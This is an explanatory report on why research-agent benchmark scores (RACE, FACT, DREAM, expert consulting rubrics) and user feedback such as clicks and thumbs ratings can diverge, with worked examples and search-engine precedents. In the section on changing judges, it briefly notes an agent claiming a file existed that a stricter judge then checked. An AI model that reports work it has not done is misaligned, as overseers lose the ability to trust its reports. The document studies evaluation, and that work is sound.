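# Why user ratings of research agents can differ from their benchmark results

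## Research agents, benchmark scores and user ratings

A research agent is a system that uses a language model to search for sources and write a cited report in answer to a question. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer general-purpose agents. Others, such as Elicit and the tools of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, specialise in scientific papers.

Benchmark scores and user feedback both provide evidence of how good a research agent is. Its developers run it on a fixed set of test questions and publish a score. Its users give answers a thumbs up or down, pick one answer over another, open or ignore the sources, complain, and come back or stop using it. The two kinds of evidence sometimes agree, but the score can also rise while complaints accumulate, and several of the possible causes have little to do with the quality of the reports.

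### From question to report

In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) released a log of about 259,000 queries that people typed into Asta, the Allen Institute's research platform, between February and August 2025. One person asked, "How often should I collect mosquitoes for dengue surveillance?" Presumably this person was running mosquito traps and needed a collection interval and a reason for it.

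Asta's report-writing tool is Ai2 Scholar QA. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the early-2025 version in enough detail to trace how it would handle the mosquito question. A moderation model first screens the question for harmful content. A language model then rewrites it in two forms, one for a keyword search over abstracts and one for a search by meaning over passages from 11.7 million full-text papers. It also turns any limits on year, venue or field, such as "since 2015", into search filters, though the mosquito question has none. The two searches return up to 256 passages and 20 abstracts, and many of these might be about trap design or other diseases. Another model, the re-ranker, reads each passage together with the question, scores its relevance, and keeps the best 50.

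The language model goes through the remaining papers one at a time, copies out the sentences that help to answer the question, and drops any paper that has none. It drafts an outline, always with a background section first, and sorts the quotations under the headings. Then it writes the sections in order, with a citation for each claim. If a heading has no quotations, the model writes that section from what it learned in training and labels the text as coming from memory. All this takes two and a half minutes on average. The user sees a list of collapsed sections, each with a title, a one-sentence summary and the number of sources. Clicking a title opens the section, and clicking a citation shows the supporting excerpt.

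*Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, divides the work of research agents into query planning, information acquisition, memory management (keeping track of what the agent has found so far) and answer generation. Scholar QA goes through its steps once, in a fixed order. Many newer agents are more flexible because they loop. They read the first results, use them to plan another search, and only then write. A looping agent might find that the right interval depends on whether the traps catch eggs or adult mosquitoes, and search for each separately.

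Any of these steps can fail, and a user who sees that an answer is missing can't tell which one did. If the report never gives an interval, the search may have missed the right paper, the re-ranker may have dropped it, or the outline may have had no place for it.

### What the makers measure and what the users leave behind

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Benchmarks for long reports usually use a rubric, a list of points that a good answer to one question must contain or avoid. A rubric for the mosquito question might require the report to name an interval, tie it to how fast the insects develop, and distinguish routine monitoring from an outbreak. Checking thousands of reports by hand is slow, so most teams use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a person. This is static evaluation, in which a system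 is scored on questions written in advance and no user takes part.

Deployment feedback is what people say or do while using the released system for their own purposes. It starts from live queries, the questions users type in, and is either explicit or implicit. Explicit feedback consists of ratings, votes and written comments, which users give on purpose. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the makers read as a sign of satisfaction, such as returning the next week or clicking on a source. Clicks are usually summarised as the click-through rate, the share of reports from which the user opened at least one linked source.

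A pairwise vote is a form of explicit feedback in which the user sees two anonymous answers to the same question and chooses one. Developers can also vote this way, as Singh and colleagues did when they voted blind among themselves to choose the language model for the public version of Scholar QA. Votes by a system's developers should be counted separately from votes by people who brought their own questions.

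Xia, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents*, make much the same distinction between offline evaluation, during development, and online evaluation, while the system is running. They argue that agents need both because fixed tests do not adapt as the setting changes and test questions can leak into a model's training data. These are good reasons to collect both kinds of evidence, but they do not help when the two disagree.

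### Why 62 points and 85% do not compare

In published results, Scholar QA scored 61.9 on the ScholarQA-CS benchmark, and 85% of the thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings that users left were positive. The higher second figure doesn't mean that users like the system better than the benchmark suggests.

The score of 62 is an average of partial credit, so a report that covers some of the required points and misses others gets an intermediate score. A thumbs rating can only be up or down. Suppose every reader would also give their report exactly 62 points. Approval would be 100% if readers pressed thumbs up for anything above 50, and zero if they required at least 70. The reports are the same in both cases, so the difference in approval comes entirely from the readers' threshold, which nobody has measured.

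The benchmark score and the user ratings also cover different reports. The benchmark uses 100 computer science questions, while the ratings come from users who asked about whatever they were working on and chose to give the report a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

The benchmark score depends partly on the set-up. When Singh and colleagues used a newer version of the judging model, the scores rose but the order of the systems stayed the same. The 62 is therefore most informative when compared with another system's score from the same judge on the same questions. The 85% also needs to be compared with the result for a second system that has the same button and similar users.

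### Three kinds of divergence

Benchmark scores and user ratings can be compared by direction even where their levels can't be compared. From here on, divergence means that benchmark results and user feedback lead to different conclusions about which system is better, whether a change helped, or what is wrong with the agents' reports. Each of these three kinds of divergence requires different data to study.

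Benchmark scores and user ratings can rank the same systems differently. In an invented example, agent A beats agent B on the benchmark, but users who see both reports side by side choose B's six times in ten. Testing for this kind of disagreement requires benchmark results and user ratings for at least two systems. It can't be detected from one system's score and approval rate, even if the two numbers seem inconsistent.

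Suppose a team makes its agent cite twice as many papers, and its benchmark score rises by four points while its share of thumbs up falls. To measure the effect of the change, the team needs both the benchmark score and the user ratings from before and after it. Ideally, the team also randomly assigns users to the old or new version during the same weeks. Otherwise, the ratings could have fallen because new users asked different questions.

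Most of the points the LLM judge deducts are for missing background, while most user complaints are about citations that don't support the sentence they follow. One system is enough to test for this difference, but total scores don't show it. Someone has to sort the lost rubric points and the written complaints into the same categories and count how many fall into each.

A benchmark and user ratings can rank two agents in the same order for different reasons. Agent A might score higher than agent B on the benchmark because of its coverage, while users rate it higher because of its brevity. A buyer choosing between the two can ignore this difference, but it matters to engineers deciding what to fix next.

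Finding no difference in user ratings is also weaker evidence of a divergence from the benchmark than finding that users prefer the lower-scoring agent. If agent A leads agent B slightly on the benchmark and forty users split evenly between them, the votes are consistent with a mild preference for A, a mild preference for B, or no preference. That sample is too small to show that the ratings and the benchmark disagree.

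### The precedent in search-engine research

Search engine researchers faced the same question around 2000. Their benchmark was a collection of documents with fixed queries and expert judgments of which documents were relevant, and they called a run on it a batch evaluation. *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, by Hersh, Turpin and colleagues, tested the ranking formula that had done best on old test topics. On those topics it beat a standard baseline by 81% on average precision, a measure that rewards putting relevant documents near the top. Then 24 librarians and graduate students searched with the two versions. They had twenty minutes per topic for tasks such as finding as many countries as they could that import Cuban sugar. They found 39% of the known answers with the better formula and 33% with the baseline. The gain was not statistically significant, and all of it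 came from the Cuban sugar topic, one of six. Turpin and Hersh ran a follow-up with a question-answering task in *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results* (2001). *The Good and the Bad System*, by Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues, reports that the better engine again gave users no significant gain.

Hersh and colleagues concluded that batch and user experiments give different results, though they warned that they had tested users on only six topics. When they reran the batch evaluation on those topics, the better formula's advantage fell from 81% to 17.6%, close to the users' relative gain of 18.2%. This suggests that most of the gap between the batch and user results came from the difference in topics rather than from involving users. However, the gains did not match topic by topic, and the topic with the largest batch gain showed no gain for users.

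People also compensate for poor tools. In *User Adaptation*, Smith and Kantor had 36 people in three groups search Google through a special interface. For two of the groups, it secretly served results from far down the list, mostly from rank 300 onwards. Those groups changed how they searched and found as many good sources as the group with normal results. Smith and Kantor point to the same pattern in the 2001 experiment, where users of the weaker engine answered as many questions correctly but typed three times as many queries. Counting only correct answers would miss that extra effort.

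Later studies found more agreement. In 2008 Al-Maskari and colleagues gave 56 students the best and the worst of three engines for each topic. With the better engine, the students saved more relevant documents (3.4 against 2.2 per topic), found the first one sooner and were more satisfied. The advantage in documents saved faded once the engines' scores were within about 30% of each other, roughly the gap that Turpin and Hersh had tested. In *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?* (2010), Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues showed 296 online workers two result lists side by side, without a search task. The majority preferred the list that a standard benchmark measure scored higher in 65% of comparisons and the other list in 27%, with the rest tied. Agreement was 72% when one list contained nothing relevant and 58% when both contained something relevant.

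Sanderson and colleagues note that a preference between two lists does not show that either would have helped anyone finish a task, and a later experiment supports this. In *Do better search engines really equate to better clinical decisions?* (2020), van der Vegt, Zuccon and Koopman gave 109 clinicians and final-year medical students 16 clinical questions. Using a search engine raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points, but the better of two engines did not help significantly more than the other. About 70% of the gap between the engines in laboratory tests disappeared once people typed their own queries, and how well people interpreted the documents affected their answers far more than which engine they used.

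It is uncertain how far this applies to research agents. An agent does the searching and much of the interpreting itself, so a user with a weak report has fewer easy ways to work around it than a searcher with a weak list of links. That might bring user ratings closer to benchmark scores. On the other hand, a fluent report can hide a poor search that would have been obvious from a page of irrelevant links.

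### An order for the checks

The search-engine experiments suggest where to look first when benchmark scores and user ratings disagree, starting with the cheaper checks. An evaluator can begin by reading how the makers arrived at the score, then read the user feedback, noting who left it and what it was about. The next step is to compare the test questions with the live queries, since a change of topics alone accounted for most of the gap in Hersh's experiment. The evaluator can then look at what users do after the first report, because people who rephrase and ask again may be making up for a weak system with their own effort. If an LLM judge produced the score, the evaluator can compare its choices with those of users on the same reports. A study with real users comes last because it costs the most and its design depends on which explanations the earlier checks haven't ruled out.

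## What a benchmark score for a research report measures

A research report has no answer key, because two specialists could write quite different, good reports on the same question. Benchmark designers therefore have to decide which qualities to score, how much weight to give each, and what to compare the report with. Any of these decisions can make the score differ from users' ratings.

### How RACE scores a report

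*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides 100 research tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, and a scoring method named RACE that other developers have since adopted. An LLM judge does nearly all the scoring. It first reads the task without any report and sets weights for four qualities: comprehensiveness, depth of insight, instruction-following and readability. It does this several times and averages the weights. Then it writes a list of criteria for each quality, with weights that add up to one.

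Next the judge reads the report alongside a reference report on the same task and marks both on every criterion. Du and colleagues added the reference because judges that saw one report at a time gave nearly everything high marks. The references are reports that Google's Gemini Deep Research produced in April 2025, so they are another agent's attempts and may contain mistakes of their own. Weighting and adding the marks gives an average for each of the two reports, and the final score is:

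score = report's average ÷ (report's average + reference's average)

Take the question about how often to collect mosquitoes, and suppose the judge marks out of ten. Under comprehensiveness it might have one criterion for covering both routine monitoring and outbreaks (weight 0.6) and another for covering both egg traps and adult traps (weight 0.4). The new report gets 8 and 3, which makes 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6. The reference gets 8 on both. With invented marks for the other three qualities, the sum looks like this:

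| Quality | Weight | New report | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 6 | 8 |
| Depth of insight | 0.30 | 7 | 8 |
| Instruction-following | 0.25 | 9 | 7 |
| Readability | 0.15 | 8 | 8 |
| Weighted average | | 7.35 | 7.75 |

The score is 7.35 ÷ (7.35 + 7.75) = 0.487, or 48.7 on the 100-point scale that most developers use. *Web$hell* (2026) explains that a score of 50 means the judge scored the report and the reference equally. A score of 48.7 therefore doesn't mean that the report got less than half of anything right.

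The formula also makes differences between reports look smaller. A report whose average is 10% below the reference's gets 47.4, and one with twice the reference's average gets only 66.7. In the original results, Gemini scored 48.9, OpenAI's agent 47.0, Perplexity's 42.3 and Grok's 40.2. Grok's score is only 8.7 points below Gemini's, but it corresponds to marks about a third lower than the reference's. Gemini's score is near 50 because the references came from the same product.

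The weights can change which report scores higher. Someone who runs mosquito traps may mainly want a direct answer. With a weight of 0.60 on instruction-following, 0.20 on comprehensiveness and 0.10 on each of the others, the same marks give a score of 52.3, and the new report beats the reference. The weights may matter less in practice, since Du and colleagues found that removing them hardly changed how often RACE agreed with human experts.

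RACE scores also depend little on citation quality. A cleaning step removes citation formatting before the judge reads the report, because long citations interfered with the scoring. Du and colleagues measure citations separately.

### The citation check

The second method, FACT, uses a language model to pair each factual statement in the report with the web address cited for it. If several statements make the same point from the same page, the model keeps only one. The software then downloads the text of each page, and the model checks whether it supports the statement.

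This produces two numbers, citation accuracy and the number of effective citations. Citation accuracy is the share of pairs in which the page supports the statement, calculated for each task and then averaged over tasks. A report without citations gets zero. The number of effective citations is the average number of supported pairs per report. If the mosquito report has 20 pairs and the pages support 16, its accuracy is 80% and it has 16 effective citations. A report with four pairs, all supported, has an accuracy of 100% but only four effective citations.

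Perplexity's agent had the highest citation accuracy of the four, at 90%, with 31 effective citations per report. Gemini's had 81% accuracy and 111 effective citations. Dividing effective citations by accuracy to estimate the total suggests roughly 25 unsupported citations in a typical Gemini report and three or four in a Perplexity one. So Gemini's agent, which had the best RACE score, also gave readers far more unsupported citations than Perplexity's. If a team publishes only its RACE score, later complaints about citations don't contradict that score, because RACE doesn't cover citations.

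FACT also excludes every statement without a citation. *ReportBench* (2025) partly addresses this by having models with web access check uncited statements too.

### Expert rubrics and automatic rejection

A benchmark's makers can ask specialists, rather than a model, to write a rubric for each question. A language model usually still does the grading, as in every benchmark that *DRACO* (2026) compares. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) used people both to write the criteria and to grade the reports.

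One benchmark has 70 management-consulting tasks, each with two to four files of source material. Many files contain deliberate traps, such as a footnote that contradicts the main text or two tables in different units. Three agents attempted every task: OpenAI's o3-deep-research, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro deep-research, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with web search. Former consultants graded the 210 results using about 15 yes-or-no checks per task, then gave marks from 0 to 3 on five criteria: accuracy of the data, soundness of the analysis, relevance, correct execution of calculations and other requested operations, and format.

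To be acceptable, a report must pass at least 80% of the yes-or-no checks, average at least 2.5 on the five criteria and have no zero on any of them. Only 11 of o3's 70 reports (15.7%) met this standard, and nine each of Claude's and Gemini's (12.9%), which is no real difference. On 45 of the 70 tasks, no agent produced an acceptable report.

A report that gets a zero on any criterion is automatically rejected, whatever its other marks are. Suppose a report passes 13 of 15 checks and gets 3 on four criteria, but 0 for data because it invented a revenue figure. The checks and the marks each count for half of the benchmark's overall score, so this report would get 83 out of 100 without the rejection rule, but the rule reduces its score to zero. In a pure average like RACE's, good structure and readable prose could partly make up for the invented figure.

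The agents differed much more in their automatic rejection rates than in their acceptance rates. The rejection rule applied to 10.0% of o3's reports, 30.0% of Gemini's and 41.4% of Claude's. o3's seven rejected reports received 35 zeros, so each scored zero on all five criteria. This seems more extreme than Asthana and colleagues' description of o3 as failing evenly across the criteria. Dropping the rejection rule therefore barely changes o3's overall score, from 61.4 to 61.5. Claude received zeros most often on data, in 22 of its 70 reports. Its 29 rejected reports had about two zeros each, so many still earned points on other criteria, and without the rule its score rises from 38.5 to 50.2.

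Whether Claude is slightly or far behind o3 therefore depends on how a reader treats a decent report with one fatal flaw. A consultant about to show a client the figures would presumably throw the report away, but someone who wants a first overview might still give it a thumbs up. Before comparing such a score with user ratings, an evaluator should work out which of these readers the users resemble.

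One expert marked each report and a second reviewed the marks, so the results don't show how often two experts would have disagreed if they had marked the reports separately. Another limitation is that all the tasks come from a single profession.

### What a static evaluation holds fixed

RACE and the consulting benchmark use different graders, but both remove most of what varies when people use a research agent for their own purposes. A static evaluation can hold up to six things constant, and fixing each one has a drawback.

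| Held fixed | What it buys | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Every agent faces the same task | The questions may differ from what users ask, and developers can tune their agents to them |
| Asker | Differences in expertise and taste between users drop out | The score can't reflect what a particular reader already knows or needs |
| Number of turns | Every agent gets one attempt | A useful clarifying question or a better second report earns nothing |
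| Date | The correct answers stay correct | Recent events go largely untested |
| Sources | Every agent searches the same pages | The stored pages may lack something that a better agent would have found |
| Judge | Scores from different months are comparable | One judge's tastes and errors affect every score |

The limit on turns can change how a product behaves. Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Bench*, wrote 89 research tasks with known answers and tested commercial agents on 66 of them. The other 23 required blocking web pages that gave away the answer, which the testers couldn't do with these products. (Their benchmark is unrelated to Du's similarly named one.) OpenAI's agent always asked a clarifying question before it started, and the testers always replied "You decide." This reply was fair to the other agents, but it removed any benefit the question might have had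 for a real user.

Chen et al. (2026) argue that comparing agents through live web search is unfair because a benchmark gets easier or harder as people add, change and remove pages. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) contrasts LiveResearchBench, which tests agents on the live web, with DeepResearchGym, which gives them a fixed collection of documents.

Bosse and colleagues tested agents built on 11 language models with both the live web and a frozen set of stored pages, to see what freezing changes. They stored a large set of web pages for each task, typically between 10,000 and 110,000 depending on the type of task. When an agent searches, their system runs a real Google search, discards every result for which it has no stored copy, and returns the rest in the usual format. Nine of the 11 agents scored lower on the stored pages. The order stayed broadly similar, but Gemini 2.5 Pro went from fourth place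 to level with o3 at the top, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking dropped from 0.48 to 0.39. Some of these differences are due to chance, since each agent did each task only twice.

Freezing the set of web pages that agents can search can make a task too hard or too easy. If the stored set lacks a key page, every agent fails. If it lacks misleading pages, agents avoid mistakes they would have made on the real web. Bosse and colleagues point out that the many ways to reach a wrong answer are harder to predict than the way to reach the right one. They also couldn't connect the commercial products that people use to the stored pages, so they tested those products on the live web, under less controlled conditions.

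It takes less work to leave the web live and ask only about things that shouldn't change. In *DeepSearchQA*, Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) wrote 900 questions that name a date or a stable source, such as the 2020 census. They call this the static web assumption. The answer key stays valid as long as the source pages stay up and unaltered, which somebody has to check from time to time. However, the benchmark can't measure how well an agent handles breaking news. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a later version could ask for the current members of a parliamentary committee, but then someone would have to keep updating the answers.

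### When the judge changes

A benchmark that uses a commercial model as its judge must replace it when the provider withdraws the model, and the new judge may score the same work differently. In May 2026 the maintainers of DeepResearch Bench replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5.5 as the RACE judge because Google was about to retire the older model. They put the new scores on a separate leaderboard. *OneDayAgent* (2026) reports that when a judge became unavailable during another project, the score for the same run fell from 80.4% to 77.3% under the replacement. The new judge was stricter. For example, it checked that a file existed instead of accepting the agent's claim that it did.

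A drop that affects every agent equally does little harm, and the order of systems survived a change of judge in the Scholar QA results. But a different judge can also change the order. *CompareDR* (2026) had three judges score the same four agents on 20 questions. DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 ranked them in the same order, but Gemini 2.5 Pro moved the agent LongCat above those of OpenAI and Anthropic. On RACE with GPT-5.5 as judge, the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) gives LongCat 55.25, ChatGPT 54.95, Claude 53.43 and Gemini 50.21. CompareDR uses a different scoring method, so its result doesn't directly overturn this one. Still, a lead of 0.3 points is too small to trust when another judge might reverse it. If users preferred ChatGPT's reports to LongCat's, their ratings would barely diverge from the benchmark result.

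### The case for fixed tests

These costs are real, but fixed tests can do several things that user feedback can't.

The most obvious advantage of a benchmark is that a team can run it again. It can score its agent before and after a change, using the same 100 questions and the same judge. Du and colleagues found that an expert needs 30 to 60 minutes to review one report properly, while their judge cost about 13 cents per report. Judging a full set of 100 reports therefore cost around $13, on top of the cost of producing them. The judge adds little noise if it stays the same. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of how judges check whether documents are current, repeated a batch of earlier judgments. The scores changed for only seven of GPT-5.5's 1,152 items and 12 of Claude's.

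A benchmark can test old and new agents on the same tasks. User ratings are harder to compare across versions because the users and their questions change, and returning users expect more. Bosse and colleagues compared an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo with models from a year later on the same tasks, and the best live score rose from 0.27 to 0.51. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have stayed flat over that year if people's expectations had risen as fast as the agents improved.

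Fixed questions also make differences between agents easier to detect in a small sample. Each agent in the consulting benchmark did the same 70 tasks, so Asthana and colleagues could compare them task by task, and the 22.9-point gap between o3 and Claude was statistically clear. If 70 users had brought each agent their own problems, some of the gap could have come from one agent getting easier problems. The testers could also plant traps whose answers they knew, which nobody can do with live queries.

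A benchmark can check things a reader would not. People ask research agents about what they don't know, so they are poor judges of whether the answer is right. One DeepSearchQA question asks for every country with between one and two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%. To someone who doesn't know the answer, a list with one country missing looks the same as a complete list. The best agent that Gupta and colleagues tested gave the full correct answer, with nothing extra, to 66% of the questions. Users would probably have been happy with many of the other answers.

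The same is true of citations. Few users will open all 111 good links in a Gemini report, let alone the bad ones. In one consulting task about delivery riders in India, Claude cited real web pages unrelated to the subject, including a programming question about stray spaces in a data file. Those links open normally, and a user who clicks on one and only glances at the page still raises the click-through rate.

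A benchmark can measure accuracy correctly and still differ from user ratings, because users may value something else. In tests by Bosse and colleagues, which ran each product only once per task, ChatGPT with the o3 model and ordinary web search did better than OpenAI's Deep Research product. They suggest that people who prefer Deep Research may want more background on an unfamiliar subject rather than greater accuracy. This is plausible, but they had no user data to test it.

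### Fluent reports with wrong facts

All of this assumes that the benchmark catches the errors, but Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *DREAM* that many benchmarks for research agents don't. A judge that can't search the web has only the report, its own training and perhaps the cited pages, so a fluent and carefully cited report can score well even if its facts are wrong or out of date. They propose giving the judge the same tools as the agent it is judging. Their system, DREAM, researches each question itself, turns what it finds into a checklist, and looks for outside evidence on the report's claims. They compared it with RACE and FACT in three experiments.

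The first test used 20 questions with fast-changing answers, such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States. Each question had three reports, one with information from December 2025 and two that simulated knowledge ending in January 2025 and January 2024. DREAM's score for covering the key information was 79 for the current reports, 45 for those with the January 2025 cutoff and 22 for those with the January 2024 cutoff. RACE's comprehensiveness score was almost the same for the current reports (50.02) and the January 2025 ones (50.04), because outdated information could satisfy its criteria. For TikTok, one criterion was whether the report gave the deadline for selling the American business, and a report with an old deadline met it. DREAM's checklist required the deadline in force at the time, January 23, 2026.

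The second experiment tested reasoning. For each of ten complex questions, Ben Avraham and colleagues produced a sound report and an equally fluent one with circular arguments and unsupported claims. RACE scores were about 9% lower on average for the flawed reports, though several flawed reports scored higher than their sound counterparts. DREAM's reasoning score was about 40% lower for the flawed reports.

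The third experiment used 15 pairs of claims, each with a true and a false version, and both versions had a citation that supported them. As false claims replaced more of the true ones, DREAM's factuality score fell steadily, while the FACT score didn't change.

This result was almost inevitable, since FACT only compares a claim with the page cited for it. The experiment proves that the blind spot exists but doesn't measure how often it affects real reports. The first experiment also used only questions whose answers had recently changed. An old report might do just as well on questions that specify a date, like those in DeepSearchQA. All three experiments are small, and the people who ran them also designed the system that performed best.

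Of three working agents tested, LangChain's open-source agent had the best citation score, 15.9 out of 100, and the worst factual accuracy score, 44.6. An agent from the Smolagents project scored only 4.8 for citations, mostly because it rarely gave any, but had the best factual accuracy score, 58.2. These results suggest that a citation score is a poor substitute for checking the facts. Users may also miss a false claim that has a matching citation, so an inaccurate report could get both a high benchmark score and high user ratings.

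Human experts could write up-to-date facts into their rubrics, but this is slow. Ben Avraham and colleagues note that one set of expert rubrics, ResearchRubrics, took more than 2,800 hours, and that such rubrics also go out of date. DREAM avoids that labour, but it costs more to run than an ordinary judge, depends on outside search services and inherits their biases. Because it searches for current facts each time, it can also give the same report a lower score a few months later. The lower score may well be correct for a report on TikTok's legal status, but a team tracking its agent over time would have to work out whether the agent had got worse or the facts had changed.

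## What user feedback measures, whom it leaves out and what it rewards

Most users of a research agent never rate its reports. Developers can study the few ratings they get or count clicks and return visits, which are more plentiful but harder to interpret. Researchers can compare these signals within one product using the Asta log.

### The signals in the Asta log

The log covers Scholar QA and a second Asta tool, Paper Finder, which returned a ranked list of papers with a short note on why each was relevant. Haddad and colleagues call either tool's output a report. Besides the queries, the log has 432,059 actions from users who agreed to share their data.

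Users gave a thumbs up or thumbs down to fewer than 2% of reports. They clicked through to a paper's page from at least 15% of Paper Finder's lists. In Scholar QA, the click-through rate was only about 4% to 5.5%, depending on the quality of the report, so clicks were more common than thumbs by a much smaller margin there.

Scholar QA users can also open the excerpt behind a citation, which counts as an evidence click. The most common action was expanding a section, but this is a weak sign of satisfaction because sections start out collapsed.

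Section clicks show which parts people read. Users skipped the introduction 43% of the time, and in 52% of reports they jumped between non-adjacent sections. The last section they opened was usually between the second and the fifth. An LLM judge reads the whole report, while a thumbs up may come from someone who opened two sections. If the report lost points for a flaw in the sixth section, the score and the rating can differ even though both are reasonable.

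Some users also wrote comments. Their most common complaints were about lack of depth and problems with citations, which benchmarks such as DeepResearch Bench also try to measure. Other comments were about taste, such as "too dense. I wanted bullet points".

Ratings are also sparse outside Asta. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of a chat tool for programmers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations.

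### Why the Asta team chose clicks

Haddad and colleagues used click-through rate as their main measure of success. They considered thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings too rare and noted that the people who give them are self-selecting. They chose link clicks over Paper Finder's evidence clicks because link clicks gave them the same measure for both tools.

They tested the choice by checking which actions were associated with a later return to Asta. Among people who had already made at least one query, link clicks were "at least as good an indicator of return as thumbs up". Among first-time users, those who gave a thumbs up were likely to come back, and those who did nothing were the least likely. Clicks therefore seem about as informative as thumbs up, and there are more of them.

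Clicks on the papers in a report could predict whether users return without measuring how satisfied they are. Someone writing a literature review has more reason than someone with a single question to open papers and to come back next week, however good the reports are.

In a second test, a language model rated the quality of Scholar QA's reports. Users clicked through from 5.5% of the reports it rated high-quality and 3.8% of those it rated low-quality, and the return rates were 62.3% and 54.7%, respectively. User behaviour was therefore consistent with the model's ratings, at least on average.

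Clicks agree with quality too weakly to be much use in judging a single report. Suppose a log has 1,000 high-quality reports and 1,000 low-quality ones. Users would click through from 55 of the good reports and 38 of the poor ones, so 59% of the reports with a click would be good. Of the 1,907 reports without a click, 945 would be good, or 49.6%. Guessing a report's quality from the absence of a click would be barely better than tossing a coin. Over many thousands of reports, though, a difference in click-through rate between two versions could be informative.

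Outsiders can check only part of this. The public files include queries, section expansions and link clicks, so anyone can recompute the click-through rates. The files don't include thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, evidence clicks or user identifiers, and without the identifiers only the Allen Institute can recompute the return rates.

### Why a missing click is ambiguous

Suppose the mosquito report gives a collection interval and explains the reason for it. One user may close the page satisfied without opening any papers. Another may also open none, but leave because the report is useless. The two visits look the same in a count of link clicks.

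In Asta's data, link clicks in Paper Finder fell by 24% between a user's first and fourth query. Haddad and colleagues think experienced users had learned to get what they needed from the list of results itself. A team that tracked only click-through rate might have concluded that the tool was getting worse for its most frequent users. Over the same span, evidence clicks in Scholar QA rose by 27%, probably because users had discovered that they could check claims that way.

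The same ambiguity arises in web search. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a result page had an AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes and places above the links, people clicked on a search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% on pages without a summary. They ended their browsing session in 26% of visits, compared with 16%. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits.

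The browsing data can't show whether the summaries answered people's questions or more people gave up. The differences remained after Chapekis and colleagues accounted for the queries' wording and length, but they caution that an observational study can't show that the summaries caused the differences.

Users may also click on a citation because they doubt the answer. In an experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ten questions and rated how much they trusted ChatGPT's short answers. Participants checked the citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), and gave those answers lower trust ratings than the ones they left unchecked. More clicks on evidence could therefore mean that users are more engaged with the sources or more suspicious of the reports.

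People can also be satisfied with answers without checking most of the references. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. For every system, the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references were less accurate. The sample is very small, but the students had more reason to open the references than ordinary users do, because they were asked to judge accuracy.

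### What the missing raters could change

Explicit ratings have a clearer meaning, but they leave out everyone who didn't rate. Suppose 1,000 people use an agent and 80 rate their report. If 68 of those 80 press thumbs up, approval among raters is 85%, but the opinions of the other 920 users are unknown.

Without further assumptions, the ratings are consistent with any approval rate from 6.8% to 98.8%. The low figure (68 of 1,000 people) applies if all 920 who gave no rating disliked their reports, and the high figure (988 of 1,000) applies if they all liked them.

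The range of possible approval rates is 92 percentage points wide because 92% of the users didn't rate. It would be just as wide with ten thousand users and the same 8% response rate. If only 2% of users rate, which is at most the share in Asta, 85% approval among raters is consistent with anywhere from 1.7% to 99.7% approval among all users.

Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires some knowledge of who rates. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, describe the problem as two equations with three unknowns: the share of users who are satisfied, the chance that a satisfied user rates, and the chance that a dissatisfied user rates. The log contains only two numbers, the counts of thumbs up and thumbs down.

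Their equations lead to a simple rule. Let κ be the number of times likelier a dissatisfied user is to rate than a satisfied one. Then:

odds of approval among all users = κ × odds of approval among raters

In the example, the odds among raters are 68 to 12, or 5.67. The answer for all users depends on κ:

| Who is likelier to rate | κ | Approval among all users |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users, by 2.5 times | 0.4 | 69% |
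| Neither | 1 | 85% |
| Dissatisfied users, by 2.5 times | 2.5 | 93% |

Morandi and Viswanathan expect dissatisfied users to rate more often, which would make a product look worse than it is. In a case they cite from one of their earlier filings, approval was 34% among raters but an estimated 83% among all users. *Reading Between the Lines* offers some indirect support. About 0.2% of the programmers' turns were extremely negative and only 0.03% extremely positive, possibly because a complaint can lead to a better answer and praise can't.

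This may not apply to research agents. Ratings of Scholar QA were 85% positive, which could mean either that nearly everyone was happy or that many unhappy users left without rating it.

Morandi and Viswanathan propose correcting the average rating with rough estimates of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users rate. They tested this on simulated feedback, treating GPT-4's scores as the true ones. When dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to rate, the plain average was off by 36 points and the corrected one by 8. When both groups were equally likely to rate, the plain average was off by only 2.5 points, and the correction increased the error to 12.5. A correction can therefore make the estimate less accurate if its assumption about the raters is wrong. Even when the correction helped, the range of uncertainty was typically about 40 points wide.

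Comparing two versions of an agent is easier because it doesn't require knowing κ, only that κ is the same for both. The version with higher approval among raters then also has higher approval among all users. This can fail if one version changes who rates, for instance by annoying people enough that they look for the rating button.

A team can also ask a random sample of users directly. If 70 out of 100 reply, the 30 missing answers leave a range of 30 points for that sample, instead of 92. Sampling adds some uncertainty, but the result doesn't depend on a guess about κ.

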